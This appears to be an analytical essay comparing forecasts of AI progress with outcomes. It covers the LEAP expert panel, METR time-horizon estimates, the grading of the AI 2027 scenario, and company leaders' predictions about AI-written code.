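LEAP has more than 300 experts, who include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and staff of AI companies, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Each month they receive new questions, state probabilities or ranges, and explain their reasoning. The first three rounds produced 1.7 million words of explanation, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The experts disagreed widely. About half of the variation in their forecasts came from differences between people, and the other half from the uncertainty each person expressed. As groups, though, the computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and industry staff gave much the same forecasts.

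Most LEAP questions are about 2030 or 2040, but AI systems have already passed several of the forecasts. In November and December 2025 the panel forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years ahead of the forecast.

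That comparison exaggerates the error somewhat. The hard section had only 15 problems, so 14% meant solving about two and 33% meant solving five. A commenter on the institute's post noted that earlier models had already solved three different problems between them, and GPT-5.2 solved two more. The problems also change over time, and the question resolves on the best score on any set, so a high score on an easy set can decide the outcome. Still, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives a later score of 53% by the end of 2025, which suggests that the experts' forecasts were much too low.

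The error on FrontierMath is much harder to attribute to a small test. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, forecast 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. He was more optimistic than most panellists. AI systems reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Only 23% of the experts had expected AI to saturate the benchmark by the end of 2030. Todd's forecast for 2026 was also lower than the forecast for 2025 that AI Digest's respondents had made eight months before he joined.

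In the round held from 20 April to 11 May 2026, panellists forecast the longest time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year at an 80% success rate. The longest reported when the round opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. With more than seven months of the year left, this result was already above the public's median forecast and less than half an hour below the other two.

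Panellists have since raised their expectations a little. In the first round and again in this one, nine months later, they rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale that puts credit cards at level 7 and electricity at level 8. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of the people who answered both times moved by no more than one level. The change is small given how large the benchmark surprises were, but it may be reasonable if panellists doubt that benchmark scores lead to effects on society.

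### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

One of LEAP's most widely reported findings came from a question about three scenarios for 2030, of slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outperforms any human software engineer and compresses years of research into weeks. The institute first reported that experts gave this scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

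*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) raised two objections, one of which was that even the survey's slow scenario involved substantial progress. In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher. Respondents had no option for stagnation, so the choice of scenarios could have led them to treat substantial progress as the minimum.

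The other objection was that panellists had predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match to reality, not how probable each scenario was. The two can differ a great deal. Suppose an expert gives a rapid world a 10% chance and a slower one a 90% chance, and expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" in the first and 15% in the second. The expected vote for "rapid" is then 21.5%, more than twice the probability the expert gives the rapid world.

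One of the report's authors, not speaking officially for the institute, replied that "best matching" covers outcomes slower than the slow scenario and that the panellists could understand this. Some people had complained that AI had already achieved the slow scenario. Asking about a future vote also lets the institute score the answers and reward accuracy, which is difficult when a scenario has a dozen parts that may not all come true. The author agreed, however, that the report should have included the "best matching" qualification.

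*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* pressed the second objection, arguing that many respondents had probably misread the question because it was so long and complicated. It recommended asking for the probability directly and adding separate questions that can be scored. The institute changed the report's wording to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario, but maintained that its main findings were unaffected.

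The critics were right about the probabilities, and the original 23% should not appear in any forecast comparison. The objection to the slow scenario has weakened. In that scenario AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems even in 2030, but in mathematics it was doing so regularly by late 2026. Neither criticism affects the forecasts of benchmark scores, which panellists gave as ordinary quantities.

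### Mathematics

Forecasters made their largest errors on whether AI could solve mathematical problems that had gone unsolved for decades. Several groups had forecast some version of this before OpenAI published its solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, and Todd reports their median date. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) drew only 17 forecasters. The LEAP figure for 2030 is from a news summary, Aigazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030*, and the 2040 figure is from the institute's own report.

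| Forecasters | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median around 2054 |
| Metaculus users | AI working independently solves a Millennium Prize problem, and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the proof | Median December 2035 |
| LEAP's median expert, 2025 | AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize problem | 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
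| Todd | AI solves a problem of this kind | 7% by December 2027 |

The researchers' median was about 28 years too late. It was also later than the date of about 2050 implied by the 27-year forecast in the 2023 survey, even though language models had improved rapidly over the intervening year.

LEAP's question was easier to satisfy, because substantial help from AI was enough. Its experts' forecast for 2040 was more accurate than their forecast for 2030. They gave 60% for 2040, which has a Brier score of 0.16, and 20% for 2030, which scores 0.64. They thought that AI would probably do this eventually, but were wrong about how soon. They also disagreed sharply about 2040, with a quarter of them giving at least 81% and another quarter giving 30% or less. Those with high forecasts often cited a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that the company and a team of mathematicians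 were close to solving one of the problems. Those with low forecasts tended to ignore the statement or dismiss it as corporate publicity.

The Metaculus question has a stricter resolution rule than the others because it requires a peer-reviewed publication as well as a proof. The wait for publication can make a forecast of a date look more accurate than the forecaster's view of AI was.

By October 2026 AI had solved one famous open problem and hundreds of others. Todd names Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, as one of the few people who had predicted such progress. Todd gives two reasons for his own 7% forecast. He had not expected AI to master FrontierMath so quickly, and he thought there would be a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. AI crossed that gap in mathematics within about a year, though expecting a larger one was plausible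 in 2025 and many sceptics did.

### Forecasters who graded themselves

Ajeya Cotra registered her forecasts for the AI Digest survey on 13 December 2024, about a week before the o3 announcement. She wrote on Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts were too high for every benchmark except FrontierMath. She did reasonably well on OpenAI's risk ratings, but expected somewhat too much public concern and much too little revenue. Cotra noted that her errors on benchmarks and revenue were the opposite of those people are usually thought to make, which are underestimating benchmark scores and overestimating practical use. She still came third of the 421 respondents.

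For 2026 she added forecasts for five pairs of practical tasks. She gave AI about an 80% chance of managing the easier task in each pair by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance of managing the harder one. She reviewed the forecasts as of 13 August on Planned Obsolescence.

| Area | Easier task (80%) | Harder task (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old: done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2: not done |
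| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party: unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests: far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video: close | Make a film that could pass for a festival entry: not done |
| Game design | Make a basic two-hour visual novel: probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure: not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad: done | Write a paper for a top journal: done in spirit |

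Cotra concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. The table is also consistent with her original probabilities. She expected AI to manage about four easier tasks and one harder task by December, and by mid-August it had managed roughly three and one. If her 80% forecasts were correct and independent, AI would have about a one-in-three chance of completing all five easier tasks, so even that result would be consistent with them. Her forecast of a 24-hour time horizon at 50% success is stronger evidence that she was too cautious, because by early March she already considered it clearly too low.

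Cotra's grading involved judgement, and she had two AI models, Fable and Sol, help with it. On the birthday party task, Fable answered that an AI had probably organised one without anyone documenting it. Sol disagreed, and Cotra leaned towards Sol's answer. She also warned that she had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks tend to be easier for AI.

Other forecasters have had trouble expressing how unsure they are. Nicholas Carlini, a computer-security researcher, asked his readers to make 30 forecasts about AI in 2027 and 2030, each as a range they were 90% sure would contain the answer. Carlini (2025) could not yet check the answers but concluded that many of the ranges were too narrow. Ranges that don't overlap can show this. Suppose 40 of 100 people give ranges entirely below 50%, and another 40 give ranges entirely above it. At least 40 people will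 be wrong whatever the result, when only about ten should be. This shows that the group is overconfident, but not which people are.

### Whether almost everyone was too slow

In October 2026, Todd compared 18 months of progress with forecasts by several groups and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated how fast AI would advance. He judged that superforecasters and the public were the furthest behind, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Of his own five formal forecasts, three were within his stated range and two were much too low.

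His choice of measures favours that conclusion. Three of the five were FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and METR's time horizon, which cover mathematics and software, the areas where AI has advanced fastest. The other two were revenue and the use of AI at work. Todd also graded forecasts for December 2026 two months early, when a forecast could already have proved too low but not yet too high, because scores could still rise. For this reason, he did not count his revenue forecast as a miss, though he thinks it may prove too optimistic.

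These biases cannot account for FrontierMath, where the score was almost three times his forecast months before the forecast date. They do matter for the claim about "almost everyone". AI Digest's respondents were close on three of five benchmarks for 2025 and too high on public concern, while Cotra was too high on most of her benchmarks. The scenario *AI 2027* also predicted progress that was too fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on the scenario's measurable predictions ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, or 75% on later data.

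Which group expects faster progress has also varied. In LEAP's spring 2026 round, superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, while the median expert said 2030. In 2022 and 2025, superforecasters may have expected slower progress than experts.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark extrapolations with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their own research. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times what OpenAI found in its internal work and 41 times what Google found. Real research tasks are messier than test tasks, so forecasters could have greatly underestimated benchmark results without being equally wrong about AI's usefulness in a typical job.

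Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often placed his forecasts halfway between that trend and the older, slower one, but the faster trend continued. He also treated low scores as if they rose by a fixed number of points. On a new and difficult benchmark, a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, so a system that has just doubled a tiny score may be only a few doublings from a high one. Todd says he corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate.

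Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not have large effects on economic output or employment by late 2026. A "no change" forecast would also have been right, so this success is only weak evidence that they understood how AI affects the economy.

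## Trend extrapolation and detailed scenarios

Todd's two mistakes concern choices that everyone who extrapolates a trend must make. The forecaster plots past results against time, chooses a scale on which they lie roughly along a straight line, fits the line and reads off its value at a later date. The choice of scale or starting date can change a one-year forecast more than any improvement in how the line is fitted.

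### Scales for benchmark scores

A straight line through percentage scores adds the same number of points every month. A forecaster can instead plot the odds of success, which are the share of tasks solved divided by the share failed. Going from 2% to 4% roughly doubles the odds (from 1:49 to 1:24), as does going from 10% to 20% (from 1:9 to 1:4). If the odds double every few months, a score that starts at 2% rises to 4%, 8%, 14%, 25%, 40% and then 57%. A forecaster who saw only the first two scores and kept adding two points would expect 14% at the end of that series.

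The choice between extrapolating the score and extrapolating its odds made a large difference on FrontierMath. The best score rose from 2% at the end of November 2024 to 40.7% at the end of 2025. Adding percentage points at the same rate gives about 66% for mid-September 2026, while multiplying the odds at the same rate gives about 87%. The actual score that month was 94%, so both forecasts were too low, but the one based on odds was much closer.

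*How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (Owen, 2024) tested extrapolation on existing scores by fitting curves to smaller language models and using the curves to predict the scores of models trained with ten times as much computing power. Predictions of the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language tasks, were off by about 6 percentage points. Predictions for individual tasks were off by 18 points, a larger error because averaging cancels many of the errors on individual tasks. The curves predict scores from computing power, so forecasting next year's score also requires forecasting next year's computing power. They also can't account for the effects of a new training method.

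Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, extended the trend in models' Elo ratings, which come from people choosing between two models' answers, and estimated which benchmark score goes with each rating. In February 2025 they predicted that the best systems would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified by the start of 2026. The result was 80.9%. They had warned that the method might be too cautious because it ignored recent gains from letting models reason for longer, but their forecast for the best systems was slightly too optimistic, and AI Digest's respondents had made almost the same error.

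### How METR estimates a time horizon

Extrapolating scores on a single benchmark stops working once they reach the maximum. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* adds that nobody can forecast how the AI systems of 2027 will score on tests hard enough to challenge them, because those tests don't exist yet. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) proposes a way around this by placing tasks from several tests on one scale with no maximum, based on how long each task takes a person.

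METR first pays skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An AI system then attempts each task about six times, and staff check the runs for cheating. METR fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the task's length. In its simplest form the curve is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

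where t is the human time, h is the 50% time horizon and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's first estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong. Those two figures imply that b is about 0.8. The curve then gives GPT-5 a 64% chance on tasks half as long as its 50% horizon and a 36% chance on tasks twice as long.

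METR's time horizons are averages over very different tasks. On tasks that take a person 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the material. An employee who knows the project would often be faster, so a two-hour horizon corresponds to less than two hours of that employee's work.

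Timing people on long tasks is expensive, and METR has few such tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the collection from 170 to 228 tasks, 31 of which take at least eight hours. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. Changing the tasks also changed the measured horizons of existing models. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while the horizon of one early version of GPT-4 fell by 57%.

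By February 2026, the best models were solving most of the long tasks in METR's suite. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the suite's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. It also gives METR's estimate of the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, which is about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model failed too few tasks for the data to constrain this length much.

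Errors in the human times affect the growth rate less than they affect the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, treating those times as uncertain. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, and counting people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because if every task takes twice as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. The growth rate would be wrong if METR had given its harder tasks to better programmers, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

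*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) questions the assumption in METR's curve that every tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans is an equal step in difficulty for AI. Fithian estimated the relationship from data instead and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks. His model also predicted held-out results better than METR's under proper scoring rules.

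Models crossing that easy stretch may explain some of the apparent speed of 2023 and 2024, but not the growth in 2025, which happened above that stretch. In METR's revised estimates, the horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, doubling about every 3.7 months.

### Turning a doubling time into a forecast

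The fitted doubling time depends heavily on where the data start.

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, enlarged set |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A horizon that doubles every 196 days grows about 3.6x in a year, while one that doubles every 89 days grows about 17x. The 89-day doubling time fits recent models better but is based on fewer models.

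The longest 80% horizon on 20 April 2026 was 1.5 hours, and the median expert in LEAP expected 3.4 hours at the end of December. That is 1.18 doublings in 8.4 months, or about one every seven months, which almost exactly matches the trend since 2019. Doubling every four months would instead give 2.1 doublings and a horizon of about 6.4 hours. Even that may be too low for the faster trend, because METR dates models by their release. If April's record holder had come out two months earlier, the same four-month doubling time would give about nine hours.

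The Mythos result that METR published on 8 May, 3 hours 6 minutes, was above both the seven-month and four-month doubling trends. Even the four-month trend had reached only 1.7 hours by then. Extrapolating from Mythos gives 6.7 hours in December with a seven-month doubling time and 12 hours with a four-month one, but forecasts that start from a record that has just beaten the trend tend to be too high. Fitting a line through several record holders is safer.

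METR published new estimates on 20 November in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reported that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. The working week is probably a 50% horizon, METR's usual headline figure, so it doesn't directly test a forecast made at 80%. If the ratio between the two were the same as for GPT-5, 40 hours at 50% would correspond to roughly 7 hours at 80%. This conversion is rough, but it supports the four-month line over the experts' median.

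Cotra forecast a 24-hour horizon at 50% success by December. The record in January was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by then. She went higher because growth might have sped up, and she gave a 20% chance to a horizon of more than about 40 hours. Like Todd, she put her median between a slow trend and a fast one, but closer to the slow one.

METR's new tests also included work that a computer can't easily grade. In one test, models designed evaluations for METR's researchers, who judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

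### Evidence that progress sped up

More than one measure shows AI capabilities improving faster since 2024. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, to compare models tested on different benchmarks. Epoch found that the best score had risen almost twice as fast since about April 2024 as in the two years before. The speed-up roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which companies train by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to problems with checkable solutions.

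How long the faster growth would last was less clear. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put METR's doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. He had seen reasonable arguments for an 8-hour horizon by August of that year, but GPT-5 fell far short of it. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) estimated growth of 10x a year, compared with 3x before 2024, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a large share of computing budgets. A doubling every 3.6 months is still 10x a year, so the predicted slowdown had not arrived by November 2026.

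AI may now be part of the reason AI models are improving faster. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, where they had access to internal data and conducted about fifteen interviews. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Their main measure was Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. Scores on it had grown 1.9x as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3x or 3x.

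METR's staff guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, Anthropic would have been improving at roughly 1.2x the old rate without AI. The staff were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the difference, and they found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica's (2026) summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

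METR is more confident in the 2x figure than the public evidence alone supports. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks give from 1.1x to 2.9x, and including other developers' models gives 1.4x. METR suggests this last figure may be lower because earlier Anthropic scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to a notice at the top of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so outsiders can't check how much that evidence should add to the case for 2x.

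The shape of the data is also open to dispute. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that it fits a single jump when Mythos appeared, followed by growth at 1.63x the old rate. A jump from one unusually large model may not recur, so this would mean slower progress in 2027 than a steady 1.9x would. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the public models alone could fit one jump with no change in pace, but that the unreleased models, which outsiders know least about, rule this out.

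Even the milder reading surprised informed forecasters. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. Anthropic may also have been slow to recognise the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's mid-July models had plausibly already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research.

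### AI 2027 as a graded scenario

If AI speeds up its own development, a straight line on a logarithmic scale will eventually be too low. Forecasters can allow for this by making each doubling take less time than the one before. Suppose the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time. Even infinitely many doublings would then take only 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months, so the curve becomes vertical after a little over three years. A small change in the 10% figure moves that date by years, and a few years of data aren't enough to estimate the figure well.

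*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, combined a curve of this kind with a story. The story follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI takes over coding in early 2027 and leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by the end of that year. It includes many specific figures so that readers can check it against events.

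In early 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 by calculating a "pace of progress" for each quantity. A pace of 1x means progress matched the scenario, and 0.5x means it was half as fast. For example, the scenario predicted that the leading company's valuation would reach $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after about six months, so progress was roughly a third as fast as predicted.

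| Prediction | AI 2027 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading US company's lead over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Computing power grew mostly on schedule, although the authors doubted that anyone had done a training run much larger than GPT-4.5's. Revenue was slightly ahead of schedule. AI's contribution to the speed of software research was behind, largely because the authors had lowered their estimate of how large it was when the scenario began. Across all categories combined, progress was 58% to 66% as fast as the scenario predicted.

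Most of the scenario's descriptions also held up. Companies advertised agents as personal assistants in 2025, and the agents struggled to attract regular users. Lifland and Kokotajlo admit that some descriptions were easy to get right, since their account of how companies train models was already true when they published it.

### The graph and the choice of metrics

The grade for time horizons depends on which of two curves counts as the prediction, because a graph the authors had shared contained an error and did not match their model. Progress at 80% success ran at 0.66x the pace of the graph's curve, but at 1.04x the pace of a central run of the model that reached full coding automation in March 2027. Just after GPT-5 scored 25 minutes, a commenter in tdo's thread read the graph as showing four hours by the end of 2025 and took this as strong evidence against the scenario's accelerating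 curve. The 0.66x figure is the right one for judging what the public was shown. The 1.04x figure is better evidence about the model, but few readers could have known that the model run was the forecast.

The overall figure has a similar problem. Seven of the fifteen graded predictions were about computing power. Counting each prediction equally gives an average pace of 75% and a median of 84%, well above the 58% to 66% that comes from counting each category equally. Lifland and Kokotajlo answer that the uncertainty is in how capable a system a given amount of computing power will produce, not in the amount of computing power, and that they can track capability directly.

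That is a reasonable defence of the lower figure, and the forecasters can't have chosen that figure to make themselves look good, because it makes their scenario look less accurate. But weighting categories equally is also a judgment. A company's valuation is weak evidence of how soon AI will automate research, so a critic could drop that category as easily as the forecasters reduced the weight of computing power.

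By mid-2026 the authors put the pace at 70% to 90%. They had dropped expired predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores and late-2025 computing power figures, so the change reflects a different set of measures as well as faster progress. Their largest error was on public concern about AI, which had not risen in the survey they used. The scenario also has the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects, which had not happened.

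### How the authors revised their own forecasts

*AI 2027* described faster progress than some of its authors expected. At the time, Lifland's median forecast for an AI that outperforms the best human programmers was 2030, about three years later than in the scenario. If progress toward that milestone were uniformly slower than in the scenario, his forecast would imply around 40% of the scenario's pace. The pace recorded for 2025 was 65%, slower than in *AI 2027* but faster than Lifland had predicted.

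Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecasts later over 2025. When they graded the scenario, Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the rapid progress it placed in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

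In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo then moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount. An AI counts as an automated coder if a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for coding. Good forecasters revise their forecasts as evidence arrives, but a median that moves by more than a year in three months can't be precise to within a year.

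After METR's assessment of Anthropic, one measure that had been behind the scenario's schedule looked closer to it. *AI 2027* projected that AI would make software research 1.9x as fast by the end of 2026, and Mowshowitz considers METR's figure several months ahead of that. The two figures differ slightly in what they cover, because METR measured growth in capabilities from every cause, including computing power.

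On time horizons, however, progress looks too slow to match the scenario. The model behind the scenario implied an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. Reaching that from May's 3 hours 6 minutes would take more than five doublings in under eight months, while a doubling every 3.6 months gives only about two. The gap looks even larger for work inside AI companies, where Naam calculates that the scenario's 80% horizons are 111 times those OpenAI found in its own research and 114 times Google's.

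## Public predictions by company leaders, analysts and critics

Most public predictions are harder to grade than those in *AI 2027*. Heads of AI companies and their critics mostly make predictions in interviews and posts. They rarely give a probability or say what would count as success, so graders have to decide afterwards what the predictions meant. The grade can depend more on that interpretation than on what happened. A strict grader holds speakers to the plain meaning of their words and the latest date they gave, while a lenient one accepts the most favourable meaning the words allow.

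### Amodei on AI-written code

In a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, on 10 March 2025, Anthropic's head Dario Amodei said he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months. He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of the code. Both remarks are in the transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). Some reporters left out the "may". Fortune (2025), for example, wrote in a photo caption that he had said AI would write all code within a year.

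"The code" could mean Anthropic's code, the code of all leading AI companies, or everyone's. Amodei introduced the prediction with "what we are finding", which suggests he meant Anthropic's, but then spoke of "the world". That autumn he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it works with. When Benioff asked whether Anthropic's model, Claude, now wrote 90% of all the company's code, Amodei said it did on many teams, but "not uniformly".

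Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, estimated in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* that AI wrote an average of about 50% of Anthropic's merged code, meaning code accepted into a shared codebase. Redwood thought that only a minority of teams had reached 90%. The average would be closer to 90% if it included every useful script, even those run once and thrown away.

Later figures come from the companies themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026. The company's filing for its stock-market listing gives a figure of more than 90% for September, according to a Chinese financial news brief, 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports Google's own figure alongside a survey by Sonar, a software company.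 Cross (2026), in *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code*, covers a newer survey by JetBrains, which makes programming tools.

| Whose code | Period | Share attributed to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Autumn 2025 | About 50% |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | More than 80% |
| Anthropic | September 2026 | More than 90% |
| Google | Autumn 2025 | 50% |
| Google | April 2026 | 75% |
| Developers in Sonar's survey | 2025 | 42% |
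| Developers in JetBrains' survey | 2026 | 47% |

On a strict reading, the prediction failed at Anthropic, at Google and in software as a whole, though it roughly came true at Anthropic on a lenient reading that includes throwaway scripts. The AI-written share of Anthropic's merged code passed 90% between May and September 2026, 14 to 18 months after the prediction, which had allowed at most six.

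The prediction was still false for software as a whole in late 2026, though nobody knows the true share of code written by AI. Sonar's 42% probably overstates the industry's share for 2025, because it averages developers' own estimates, includes code that AI only "significantly assisted", and comes only from people who used AI at work. The same developers expected 65% for 2027. The Information asked Claude to grade its maker's prediction in autumn 2025, and Claude gave it an F, which was right for the industry as a whole. Claude also estimated that AI wrote 20% to 25% of the code that reached production, but a chatbot's estimate is poor evidence.

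Amodei's forecast missed by 40 percentage points, which is less than a forecast of no change would have missed by. Anthropic says that Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of its merged code before February 2025, so someone who expected no change would have forecast perhaps 3% for that autumn and missed by 47 points. Redwood takes Amodei's words to imply roughly a 65% chance of reaching 90% within six months. That forecast has a Brier score of 0.42, worse than the 0.25 he would have got for giving it a 50% chance.

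The share of code that AI writes is also a poor measure of how much faster people work, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. Anthropic's engineers merged 8x as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced 4x as much with AI, which Anthropic also thinks is somewhat high. The filing then reported more than 45x as much code per engineer in the third quarter. It is hard to believe that engineers became five times as productive in three months. It seems more likely that the company changed what it counts or that its staff let AI generate code more freely.

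### Agents at work and AI smarter than any person

In January 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that "we may see the first AI agents join the workforce" that year, with a substantial effect on what companies produce. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026), on a website that grades such claims, lists this prediction first. The word "may" makes it almost impossible to falsify, and "first" means a single company using agents this way would be enough to fulfill it. On a lenient reading, the prediction came true, because agents changed how Anthropic produced software in 2025.

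A strict grader would expect a visible change in the output of ordinary companies. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used 300 million records of software work at 718 firms to compare firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Both coding assistants and agents made programmers more productive at writing code, but the firms' software output did not rise to match. With agents, the bottleneck was review, as colleagues took longer to check the code, commented more and sent more of it back. Output may still have risen somewhat, so the finding doesn't refute Altman's prediction. But it is far from agents taking a place in the workforce, and a strict grader would count the prediction as a miss.

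Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, predicted more than once in 2024 that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. Inhumain's *AI Prediction Scorecard* dates one of these predictions to April. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports another from late that year, along with Musk's claim that AI would "100%" exceed all humans combined by 2030.

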